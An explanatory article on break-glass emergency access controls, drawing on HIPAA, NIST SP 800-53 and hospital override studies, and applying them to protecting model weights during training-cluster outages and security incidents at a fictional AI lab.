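# Break-glass access: emergency overrides of role and separation-of-duty rules, and their use around AI model weights

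## What break-glass access is and which rules it overrides

Break-glass access is a way, set up in advance, to override a computer system's normal access rules in an emergency, provided that the system records the override and somebody reviews it afterwards. A doctor can use it to open the chart of an unconscious patient who is not hers, and a cloud engineer can use it when the ordinary login has stopped working. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) traces the name to fire alarms that a person sets off by breaking a glass cover. The cover doesn't physically stop anyone from setting off the alarm, but it makes a false alarm conspicuous and the broken glass remains as evidence.

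Break-glass access started in disaster management and health care and spread to ordinary business software. By 2009, vendors had built it into products such as Virsa Firefighter and Oracle's Role Manager, according to Brucker and Petritsch, researchers at the software company SAP. Financial regulation had made access policies so complicated that they risked blocking the work they were meant to protect.

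Companies that train large AI models have a similar need. When machines in a training cluster fail or intruders get in, the people who respond may need access that the rules normally forbid, sometimes to the systems where the company keeps its model weights.

### What the weights are and who can read them

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Producing them takes a great deal of computing, but copying them takes almost none. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and a company cannot revoke that copy the way it can close a customer's account.

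The example from here on is a fictional lab whose model has one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, so the weights take up about 2 terabytes. They fit on a single consumer drive and take roughly 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit network link. The lab's checkpoints, the saved copies from which training can restart, also hold the training state and can be several times larger, but a thief can copy only the weights.

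Encrypting the weight files protects them if someone steals a disk, but usually not from an administrator of a machine that runs the model. To run the model, the software has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory, because the processors compute on the plain numbers. An administrator can normally read any program's memory, take the decryption key the program is using, or swap in a modified program that writes the weights somewhere else. Some processors can encrypt memory so that the machine's own administrator can't read it, and a lab that has deployed this everywhere is better protected. Without it, an engineer whose job is to replace failed network cards can usually read the weights, despite having no need for them.

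### The normal rules

The first layer of rules is role-based access control. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a scheme in which an organisation attaches permissions to roles, and people get those permissions by being assigned a role. For example, when a lab hires a hardware engineer and puts her in the infrastructure role, she can restart machines in the cluster. NIST warns that the scheme raises the risk when a role carries more access than its holders need.

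At the fictional lab, people in the infrastructure role repair machines. People in the custodian role approve copies of the weights but have no login on the machines. Nobody may hold both roles.

That last rule is a separation of duty, which forbids one person from doing certain combinations of tasks. NIST says its purpose is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. One dishonest engineer at the lab cannot both copy the weights and approve the copy, so she has to recruit a custodian, which is risky. Static separation of duty forbids one person from holding two conflicting roles, as the lab does with the infrastructure and custodian roles. Dynamic separation of duty lets a person hold both roles but not use both in the same session or piece of work. For example, an engineer may write changes to the code that launches training jobs and may approve other people's changes,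 but may not approve her own.

Standing access is access a person holds whether or not she needs it, such as an on-call engineer's login that works on every machine in the cluster at all times. With just-in-time access, a person requests access for a short period through the normal approval system. For example, the engineer asks for machine 412, the shift lead approves, and the login expires after two hours. Just-in-time access is the better default and removes many of the reasons for wanting an override, but it still requires a working approval system and an approver who answers and agrees.

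An administrator can read a machine's memory, so the ban on holding both roles would offer little protection if the infrastructure role included administrator rights on every machine. The lab's system therefore grants those rights just in time, and only on machines with no weights loaded.

Suppose the storage holding the last good checkpoint begins to fail at three in the morning. An infrastructure engineer could copy the checkpoint to healthy disks, but copying weights requires a custodian's approval, and no custodian is answering. If she overrides the rule, she both makes the copy and, in effect, approves it. Until the override ends, the lab has no separation of duty for copying weights, and her legitimate repair looks much like the theft the rule was meant to prevent.

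### Two kinds of locked door

Hospital staff use "break-glass" for two situations, and the distinction also applies in an AI lab. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, a group of medical-equipment trade bodies, covers operators who cannot log in because normal authentication has failed or will not complete. They are entitled to access, but the system cannot confirm who they are.

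The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a form of break-glass access in which the user can log in normally but a particular patient's chart is restricted. To open the chart, the user must authenticate again and enter a specific business reason, and security or compliance staff track each access. One reason for these restrictions is that hospital employees are often patients where they work.

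At the lab, the first situation is a crash of the server that checks logins. The engineer needs a way in that does not depend on that server and gives her only the permissions she had before the crash. The second is the failing checkpoint, where she can log in but the rules block the copy. Separate emergency paths for the two situations take more work to maintain, but they keep the weights out of reach during login failures, which are more common and routine. Many organisations would instead use one all-powerful emergency account for both, which is simpler but lets an engineer copy the weights when only the login server has failed.

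### The classic four steps

Brucker and Petritsch summarise the usual way of setting up break-glass access as a procedure with four steps.

1. Create the emergency accounts in advance. Staff then have time to think about what each account may do and what the system will record about it. This is a pre-staged account.
2. Distribute them so that people can get at them in time. The details may sit on a printed page, a magnetic-stripe card, a smart card or a token, sometimes literally in a glass cabinet.
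3. Monitor their use. Somebody examines the audit records on a regular schedule, and the system can also alert the security administrator the moment an account becomes active.
4. Clean up afterwards, following a procedure written beforehand.

The steps are sound, but in the last one the lab has to do more than change a password or disable the account. The 2 terabytes that the engineer copied to other disks would remain, and that copy would be as useful to a thief as any other, even though she made it for good reasons. Cleanup has to include finding and deleting the copy or bringing it under the custodians' control.

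The second step also has a weakness, because the password in the sealed envelope works all year. If several people share it, the records will show that the emergency account read the checkpoint, but not who was using the account. NIST tells organisations to weigh this loss of accountability before they permit shared accounts, and to have a process for changing a shared password when somebody leaves the group.

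Brucker and Petritsch also object that emergency accounts typically have very broad powers, up to those of "root", the unrestricted administrator, and are kept separate from the regular policy. That separation is clear, but it makes it harder to analyse in advance what the policy as a whole allows. Someone checking the lab's roles would conclude that no one person can copy the weights, even though a person using an emergency account could. Brucker and Petritsch propose writing the override into the access model itself, permission by permission, which removes the need for pre-staged accounts.

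### What HIPAA requires

The best-known legal duty to provide emergency access comes from the Security Rule of HIPAA, the American health-insurance and privacy law. The rule requires hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them to have procedures, and use them as needed, for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii), *Technical safeguards*, in eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation, as of 9 July 2026).

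The paragraph requires only that patient data remain obtainable in an emergency. It does not define an emergency, set a time limit, list who may act, or mention overriding anything. Two neighbouring requirements provide some accountability, because each user must have a unique identifier and the organisation must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in its systems, including emergency use. Automatic logoff is only "addressable", which means that an organisation may use an equivalent measure or document why automatic logoff is not reasonable for it.

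An organisation can therefore meet the requirement on paper with a very short policy. The policy part of the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* (2017) is one sentence stating, in effect, that the university's IT department implements procedures so that authorised staff can reach patient data in an emergency. The procedures may well be detailed, but the published policy is about maintaining access for authorised people and does not specify whether anyone may exceed their normal rights.

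The Security Rule may change, though not soon. On 6 January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a broad revision, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Among other things, it would abolish the "addressable" category and make every specification mandatory. Automatic logoff would therefore become mandatory, as the emergency access procedure already is.

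TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that in March 2026 the director of the responsible office told a conference that the office had not decided which of the proposals, if any, to adopt. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda then moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 (Mondaq, *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*). HHS issued a final HIPAA rule on 16 November 2026, but it concerns privacy, and National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the security changes. The wording quoted above remains the law until then.

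### What NIST SP 800-53 asks for

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, is much more specific. US federal agencies must use it, but private AI developers can choose whether to, unless a contract requires it. NIST published the current revision in 2020, and its August 2025 amendment did not change the controls on accounts, access enforcement or separation of duties.

Under NIST's account management control (AC-2), an organisation sets up emergency accounts in response to a crisis, when it needs them quickly, so activating them may bypass the normal authorisation process. An enhancement, AC-2(2), has the system remove or disable these accounts automatically after a period the organisation sets, rather than at an administrator's convenience. NIST also lists emergency accounts among the types an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

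NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from infrequently used accounts, such as a local login for when the network is down, which it says may also be called "accounts of last resort". Accounts of last resort remain available and have no automatic removal date. The pre-staged account in the four steps, left sealed for a year or more, looks much closer to an account of last resort than to a NIST emergency account. An engineer at the lab who reads "emergency account" in AC-2(2) may be wrong to assume that the sealed account will expire by itself. If the lab wants an expiry, it has to set one on the login session, on the permissions the account receives, or on the password after each use.

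AC-3(10), "audited override of access control mechanisms", is the NIST control closest to break-glass access. The organisation defines the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. NIST's examples of when an override may be needed are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. The second example is broad enough that a stalled training run might qualify at a company whose business is training models, and the company would have to decide in advance whether it does.

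Two more controls limit what an override should allow. AC-5, on separation of duties, says that security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. This separation must also hold during an emergency, because an override is justified only if the engineer using it cannot edit its log. AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. NIST recommends this to reduce the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair do not always act together.

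### Too hard to open, too easy to open

NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Requiring a second approver, which guards against an insider acting alone, can also prevent a lone engineer from dealing with failing disks.

Brucker and Petritsch describe all security policy as a trade-off between the risk of exposing something by accident and the benefit of letting people use it. They think the trade-off is sharpest in exceptional cases, where people run processes that are seldom used and so poorly tested. Suppose the lab keeps its emergency password in a safe, requires two custodians to open it, and checks their identities through the same login server that has just crashed. The password is well protected on paper, but when the checkpoint fails, nobody can get the password out, the disks fail,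 and the lab loses all the training it had done since the previous good copy. Some of the engineers will probably start keeping a private key for next time, which gives the lab an emergency path that nobody designed or records.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose any infrastructure engineer can open the path by typing a reason, and each override lasts eight hours. If the team uses it three times a day, one after another, for real but minor faults, the path is open around the clock. The infrastructure role then has, in effect, standing access to the weights, though nobody at the lab decided to grant it and the records show only approved procedure. An insider, meaning an employee who misuses legitimate access or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, needs only to type a plausible reason. How often people use an override therefore matters as much as how well they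 guard it, and hospitals have the longest records of how often overrides are used.

The consequences of the two mistakes also differ from those in a hospital. A doctor who is wrongly refused access may lose a patient, while a wrongly opened chart is a serious breach of privacy but limited to one person, so hospitals have good reason to favour access. At the lab, a wrong refusal during a hardware fault usually wastes time and money, while wrongly granted access can put the whole model in someone else's hands for good. This is a reason to make the weights harder to reach in an emergency than hospital charts. But if an intruder is already copying the weights, every minute that responders wait for approval gives the intruder more time to finish, and the copy takes only 27 minutes.

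## Estimating how often the override will be used, from hospital records

A lab setting up break-glass access has to guess how often people will use it. That guess determines how many reviewers the lab needs and how many hours a month someone can reach the weights outside the normal rules. Researchers have counted overrides in hospitals since at least 2006 and found them to be much more common than the word "emergency" suggests.

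The hospital systems below let staff who can log in open a record that their role does not cover, once they give a reason.

### Overrides as daily routine

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on overrides. They found that overrides were too frequent and too widespread to count as exceptional. The log was also too large, and the recorded reasons too often ready-made or uninformative, for anyone to feasibly check it for misuse.

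The published Norwegian figures disagree. Hystad's 2014 master's thesis on access control in patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, takes its figures from Røstad's later doctoral work on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff there used the ordinary override 54,096 times, or 17% of all look-ups, and the emergency override 67 times, or 0.07%. Those percentages can't share a denominator, because if 54,096 is 17% of the total, 67 is about 0.02%. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, instead reports that 12,298 staff used overrides to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Since 67 is 0.07% of 100,000, the smaller percentage may be a share of patients rather than look-ups. The raw counts are safer to use than the percentages.

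Hystad took his own numbers from an extract of the record system at Sørlandet, a hospital trust with 6,576 users. The system has two kinds of override: "green light", for access that is lawful and ordinary from the user's point of view but that the rules did not provide for, and "blue light", for emergencies. In August and September 2013 staff used the two 33,577 times, about 550 times a day. Of those uses, 180, or 0.5%, were blue.

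Norway's security code for the health sector tells hospitals to follow up every emergency use as a deviation from normal practice. At Sørlandet that meant three cases a day, which is manageable. Reviewing all 550 a day at five minutes each would take six people working full time.

At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, staff used overrides for about 15% of the documents they opened, according to a 2008 project that Hystad cites. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) reports 20,540,708 accesses at the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires between July 2013 and June 2014. In 15% of them, the normal rules did not cover the user, and the system asked for a reason. That is about 3 million overrides in a year, or 34 a month for each of the hospital's 7,500 staff, compared with an average of two to three a month for each user at Sørlandet.

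The share of look-ups is similar in three places, but the rate per person differs by a factor of thirteen. Some of the difference must come from the rules. In Buenos Aires, for example, an outpatient doctor did not have to give a reason if the patient had a recent or scheduled visit, and other staff had other exemptions.

A lab can't use either rate as its own estimate, because engineers access checkpoints far less often than nurses open charts, but the mix of ordinary and emergency use probably does carry over. When an override is the easiest way to do ordinary work that the rules missed, that work will make up nearly all of its use. Sørlandet's green light provided another route for such work, which presumably helped keep use of the blue light rare. A lab with only one override path would have trouble picking out its few emergencies from the routine uses.

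### What a warning screen changes

A 2005 Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists read genetic information. At São João Hospital Center in Porto, the second-largest hospital in Portugal, the board and ethics commission decided who belonged to the group, but the record system did not enforce their list until the spring of 2009. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, examined the log for the 18 months from November 2007 and found that people outside the group made 842 of the 1,001 accesses to genetic reports.

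In May 2009 the hospital added a screen that explains the law, warns of possible consequences and requires a reason. Between then and December 2012, people outside the group tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times. They went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%), nearly always by closing the window instead of pressing the decline button.

The 45% probably overstates how many people the warning deterred. The three heaviest users also gave up often, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some people close the window, find no other way in, and try again. Each such case would count once as abandoned and once as completed. The warning also didn't change outsiders' share of completed accesses, which was 84% both before and after the screen was added.

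Total attempts rose from about 55 a month to 144 while the number of genetic reports rose from 2,875 to 7,774, so attempts per report stayed roughly level. The rise in total attempts does not by itself show that the policy failed.

These figures allow a rough test of forecasting from an old log. Before the screen was introduced, outsiders opened about 47 reports a month. Multiplying that by 2.7, the growth in stored reports, gives a forecast of 126 attempts a month, and the actual average was 127. The match is partly luck, since the report counts are totals for each period and the later attempts include retries. Still, before enforcing a new rule, a lab can make a similar forecast by checking last month's ordinary accesses against the rule, counting those it would refuse, and scaling the count for growth. This forecasts attempts, and there will be fewer overrides because some people will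 give up when they see the warning.

### How stated reasons decay

The Porto screen offered two fixed reasons and a text box for any other reason. People claimed urgency in 40% of overrides and chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" in 27%. They used the text box in the remaining 33%, and in about half of those 1,008 entries the writer claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have requested the test.

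Individual users tended to give the same reason each time. The three heaviest users made 394 overrides, 13% of the total. One claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides, another claimed to belong to the group in all 131, and the third typed the same sentence about having requested the exam 124 times.

Written reasons then fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with the two years before. Ferreira and colleagues could not say why. Staff may have needed the reports less, switched to the fixed reasons, or found the same information on paper or in another program.

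The drift in Buenos Aires is easier to explain. The screen there had one option, "patient under my care", that took two clicks, and another, "other justification", that required typing. Use of the typed option fell sharply between the first half-year and the second. Alassia and colleagues compare this to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they see constantly. They also note that new residents start in June and July, which may have inflated use of the typed option in the first half. Of the 1,060,217 reasons staff typed, 52% were nonsense or acronyms of uncertain meaning.

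At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent override users did not consciously choose a reason. Researchers interviewed 17 frequent users there. About half called the procedure irritating, and the rest said one gets used to it.

A lab should therefore expect the reason field to lose much of its value within the first year. The system can record other facts automatically, such as the machine, the files opened, the amount of data read and the incident number. Røstad and Edsberg came to a similar view, that hospitals could learn from their logs how to reduce overrides if the logging were more structured and detailed.

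### Turning repeated reasons into normal permissions

The readable reasons are still very useful. In Buenos Aires, nutrition staff accounted for 203,693 of the typed entries, referrals for 131,946 and billing for 124,681, together 43% of the total. The hospital's rules had not covered these ordinary jobs, and it updated them to include the newly discovered cases.

Sørlandet's log has the same pattern. The largest categories were internal control and quality assurance (10,031 overrides), enquiries from a clinician treating the patient (6,733) and follow-up work (4,844). Multiplying Hystad's average number of overrides per person in each job by the number of people in that job shows that secretaries and administrative officers made about half of all overrides, though they were a tenth of the users. Doctors made about 16%. The access rules were based on who treats the patient, so they did not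 allow for the access that administrative staff needed.

When staff keep giving the same reason for overrides, the normal roles are wrong and the organisation should change them. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in their log to start working out how staff could get the same access without an override. Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care, which is often unpredictable. In the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, Magnus Bergström, who coordinated audits of eight providers, says a provider must analyse what staff need before it can give them the right level of access.

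Adding reasons to the menu that staff choose from when they override is a poor way to apply the rule. It makes the log tidier, but each use of a new reason is still an override. Røstad recommended adding six reasons, including requests from patients or relatives and the release of information to insurers. By 2013, Sørlandet's system had reasons matching four of the six. Enquiries from patients, relatives and treating clinicians, together with document requests from insurers and legal or public bodies, still accounted for 14,711 overrides, 44% of the total.

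Hystad ran a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires and ranks the answers from earlier rounds. The users on the panel ranked the lack of suitable automatic access first among their problems, just ahead of the lack of suitable reasons in the menu. The panel agreed only weakly on the order (0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the ranking is not strong evidence by itself.

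Wider roles also have drawbacks. Sørlandet had already granted more access than it first wanted to, partly because staff found overrides cumbersome, and there were still 550 overrides a day. Porto could not simply enlarge its authorised group, because the law reserves genetic information for specialists in the field.

At an AI lab, adding permissions to roles to reduce overrides may weaken security too much. Suppose infrastructure engineers override the rules every week to copy checkpoints. Adding the copy permission to their role would end these overrides, but it would also remove the separation of duty and give all of them standing access to the weights. The lab would do better to change the work so that the engineers no longer need the permission.

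Computerised medicine-dispensing cabinets on hospital wards are a useful comparison. A pharmacist normally verifies an order before a nurse takes the drug from the cabinet, but an override lets the nurse take it without that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines*, a review of the research, reports several studies that found overrides were used more often than necessary. Suggested causes include confusion about which overrides the hospital permits, insufficient training and queues at the cabinet.

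The remedies in the review keep the pharmacist's check. One is for doctors to prescribe in time, so that nurses don't have to take the drug before it is ordered. Another is to allow an override only for a stated medical indication, which would also let the system's administrator see why nurses keep needing it. If a lab's log shows many overrides with the reason "no custodian answered", the lab should add a custodian to the night shift and keep the approval step.

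### What nobody can tell from a log

An override log doesn't show whether a given override was honest. In Porto, 834 users, some possibly counted more than once, justified overrides by claiming to belong to the authorised group. Either the list of authorised staff was out of date or staff had learned which reason would get them access. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether their three heaviest users were malicious, careless or missing from the list. Alassia and colleagues had the same difficulty because anyone could choose any reason and nobody verified it.

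Screening the log with software is of limited help. Oslo University Hospital used software to score about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns. The software gave 150 of them an especially high score, and department heads followed up on 29. In surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Hystad recommends investigating why the software caught so few cases.

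The log also doesn't show when people failed to access something they should have. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading something they ought to have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them. An engineer who lets a disk fail because she doesn't want to explain an override leaves no entry, so a low count can mean that the override process is working well or that people are afraid to use it.

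### From one month of overrides to a forecast

Suppose the fictional lab has 2,000 machines and has run its emergency path for 30 days. The invented log below lists 52 overrides. The lab first groups them by what the engineer did, as recorded by the system, and only then reads the reasons engineers typed.

| What the override allowed | Typical reason | Overrides | People | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
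| Reading error logs on a machine with weights loaded | "job crashed" | 27 | 14 | Send the logs to a separate server that engineers can read |
| Restarting a storage server at night | "no approver awake" | 13 | 5 | Put an approver on the night shift |
| Copying a checkpoint off failing disks | "disk errors" | 3 | 3 | Keep as an override and replace the disks |
| Cutting off a machine after a suspicious login | "possible break-in" | 1 | 1 | Keep as an override |
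| Unclear | "fix" | 8 | 2 | Ask the two engineers |

The number of people matters as much as the number of overrides. Fourteen engineers used the override 27 times for the same task, which means the infrastructure role doesn't fit the job. The eight unclear overrides come from two people. They may be in the wrong role, like the Porto user who claimed group membership 131 times, or they may have something to hide. The lab should talk to them before it changes anyone else's permissions.

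The override use in the first row is also the most dangerous, because the engineers only want to read error messages but get administrator rights on a machine with weights in memory. Moving the logs elsewhere removes 27 exposures a month and gives nobody new access to the weights.

To forecast overrides, the lab multiplies each row by the expected growth and by the share of overrides it expects to remain after the fix. If the cluster grows from 2,000 machines to 3,000, every row except the break-in should grow by about half, as the attempts in Porto grew with the number of reports. Without any fixes, the lab should expect about 78 overrides a month. If the fixes to the first two rows remove nine-tenths of those rows' overrides, the forecast falls to about 24. Sørlandet's experience suggests the fixes may remove fewer, and if they remove only half, the forecast is about 48.

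If each override lasts two hours and none overlap, 78 a month would keep the path open for 156 hours, or 22% of the time, while 24 would keep it open for 48 hours, or 7%. If reviewing each override afterward takes half an hour, the lab would need 39 hours of reviewers' time a month in the first case and 12 in the second.

The four real emergencies are too few for a precise forecast. If they happen independently, four in a month is compatible with a long-run monthly average anywhere from one to ten. Often they are not independent, because a single power failure can lead to twenty overrides in a night, so the lab should count incidents as well as overrides and staff for a bad month. Overrides in the routine rows are easier to predict. If their next count is well above the forecast, either the log server lacks something the engineers need or they are overriding out of habit, and the lab can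 find out which by asking the people in the first row.

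## Sorting outages and security incidents by the access they need

The fictional lab overrode its rules 52 times in 30 days. A training run on its whole cluster of 2,000 eight-processor machines would probably stop three or four times as often. Most of those stops don't require anyone to override a rule, and very few require anyone to see the weights.

### How often training runs stop

In large training runs, thousands of GPUs usually work synchronously, each processing part of the data and exchanging results with the others at every step. A single failure can therefore halt all of them until the job restarts from its last checkpoint.

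In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Meta's clusters have since become larger and, per machine, more reliable. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with a calculated 3.8 for Llama 3, at eight GPUs to a server. On the newer cluster, the GPUs' attached memory was the largest cause, at 23%, and software bugs caused 7%. At 100,000 GPUs, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which would leave the cluster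 training only 44% of the time.

Small clusters also have failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 machines with 504 GPUs. That is 4.9 failures per 1,000 machines a day, though Lablup and Meta count failures differently.

### How many stops need a person

During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled everything else. Meta does not define "significant", and three events are a weak basis for a forecast.

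The 32,000-GPU job gives a better idea of what automation can't fix. Numerical errors caused 37 of its 678 interruptions. They included silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. These interruptions often required manual investigation, which took several hours to several days. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, so the number of investigations may have been closer to seven.

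Over 73 days on Lablup's cluster, staff restored training in 17 of 21 cases and automatic retries restored it in the other 4. Median downtime was 3.3 hours for manual recoveries and 1.9 hours for automatic ones, but the software probably handled the easier cases. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long ones to nights and weekends.

Scaled up to a year, those counts give the following numbers of overrides.

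| Cluster | If every interruption opened the path | If only the manual cases did |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,000 GPUs | 2,800 | 20 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 3,400 | 35 to 180 |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 GPUs | 105 | 85 |

If each override lasted two hours and none overlapped, 2,800 overrides would keep the path open for 64% of the year, while 20 would keep it open for 40 hours. The smallest cluster needs more manual recoveries than the Llama 3 cluster did, so automation quality seems to matter more than the number of machines.

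Even the figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because a case that needs a person doesn't always need an override. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) lists 300 incidents that ByteDance's system resolved in two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. In 199, software removed the faulty machine and restarted the job. Another 51 were restarts that people requested in order to change the code or data, which developers can do with their normal permissions. The list leaves out incidents the system failed to resolve, so it doesn't show how often engineers had to step in.

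When ByteDance's system can't tell which machine is at fault, it may remove a group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. This wastes some hardware for a while, but the job restarts sooner and nobody has to log in to a machine with weights loaded to find the fault.

When people investigate a failure, they mostly read logs. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 reports of failed training jobs on a large cloud platform and found that 89.9% required detailed manual analysis of the logs. Users filed these reports to get help, so the sample leans towards difficult cases. A job can write several terabytes of logs a day, very little of it useful.

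### What each incident requires

The table sorts six kinds of incident by what the responder needs to access. "Keys" covers passwords, access tokens and the keys that decrypt stored files.

| Incident | Machines | Logs | Keys | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed accelerator or network link | Yes, to remove, reset or replace the part | Yes | No | No |
| Storage fault | Yes, the storage servers | Yes | No, if the files stay encrypted | Only to move the files, without reading them |
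| Damaged checkpoint | Yes, to test the suspects | Yes | Only for the program that checks the file | Yes, some of the values |
| Loss of the login system | Yes, the login servers | Yes | Yes, one that works without the login system | No |
| Suspected theft of credentials | Yes, to isolate and rebuild them | Yes | Yes, to cancel and replace them | No |
| Suspected copying of weights | Yes, to cut their connections | Yes, for network and storage | Yes, to cancel them | No |

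Only a damaged checkpoint requires anyone to look at the weights themselves, and even then the responder needs to see very few of them. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, jumped to enormous values. They traced the parameters to the machine that had held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. At two bytes each, the 32 parameters take up 64 bytes of a 4-terabyte model. A program that scans the checkpoint and reports outliers could have found them without giving an engineer a copy of the weights.

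Checkpoints are damaged often enough to matter. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. A lab with Google's rate would investigate 26 to 52 events a year, and staff would be most tempted to use an override that opens the weights during these investigations.

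A storage fault is less clear-cut. An engineer who moves encrypted files off a failing disk can't use them without the key. She can probably get the key if she is an administrator on a machine that is running the model, so the lab has to keep access to the files separate from that administrator access during the repair.

Hardware faults are the most common problem and need the least access, but they can require repair by a vendor's technicians, who hold no role at the lab. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that rate applies to whole machines, the lab would have 40 to 100 broken machines a month.

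Responders don't always know which row an incident belongs in. A machine that drops off the network may have a bad cable or an intruder. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began in July 2026 with a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine. An engineer might at first mistake that for a faulty job. Since every row needs logs, a lab can give responders the logs at once and require them to identify the incident before they get further access.

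### What a 30-minute wait costs

Suppose a run on all 16,000 of the lab's GPUs has stopped, and the engineer who can fix it has to wait 30 minutes for a second approver. The wait wastes 8,000 GPU-hours. The cloud company Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100, the type of GPU Meta used for Llama 3, at $4.50 an hour. That price took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, the wait costs $36,000.

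The same wait costs $68,000 on Nvidia's newer B200, which Nebius rents at $8.50 an hour. It costs $18,800 on a one-year H100 contract, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. A lab that owns its GPUs doesn't pay rent but loses the same amount of computing.

Lablup's cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of training with each abnormal stop, and reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. The same delays would cost the fictional lab about $110,000 even if nobody had to wait for an approver, and waiting adds a third to that cost.

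At the Llama 3 rate of 20 manual cases a year, waiting for a second approver would cost $720,000. That may justify paying for more approvers at night, but a company that trains trillion-parameter models can afford the waits. If all 2,800 interruptions had to wait, the cluster would be idle for 58 days a year, at a cost of about $100 million. The lab should require a second approver only for the few repairs that need a person and let software handle the rest without approval.

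Better training software also makes waiting cheaper. Salpekar and colleagues split the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, and when one group fails, the others keep training. If a failure at the lab stopped only 4,000 of its 16,000 GPUs, the half-hour wait would cost $9,000.

A hospital can't calculate the cost of delay in this way, because a patient can't be restored to an earlier state. When a training run stops, the lab can resume it from a checkpoint, so it can usually wait for an approval.

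### When waiting is worse

The calculation fails when somebody is copying the weights. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link takes 27 minutes, so an approval that takes 30 minutes comes too late, and even a five-minute wait lets out 375 gigabytes, nearly a fifth of the model. Copies inside the cluster are much faster. At full speed, the 200-gigabit storage network on Lablup's machines could move 2 terabytes in 80 seconds, before any approver could answer.

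The responder can stop the copy without reading the weights. She needs to cut the machine's connections and cancel the credentials it is using, and both steps reduce access. If she is wrong, the lab loses $72,000 an hour on the stopped run until somebody reverses the decision. The lab can therefore let one person on call do this alone and keep the second approver for actions that increase access. An insider could use this power to sabotage a run, but the run can restart. The responder should disconnect the machine but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold the only evidence of what the intruder did.

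Stolen credentials are urgent for a similar reason, since every hour of delay can add machines to rebuild and credentials to replace. At Hugging Face, the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

Silent data corruption also gets worse with time while the run continues. Wan and colleagues point out that one machine's corrupted results can contaminate the update that every other machine applies. The lab keeps paying for training it may have to throw away, and the checkpoints it saves may be corrupted. Here too, the urgent step is to stop the run, which anyone on call should be able to do. The investigation takes hours or days, so waiting half an hour for approval to examine the weights hardly matters.

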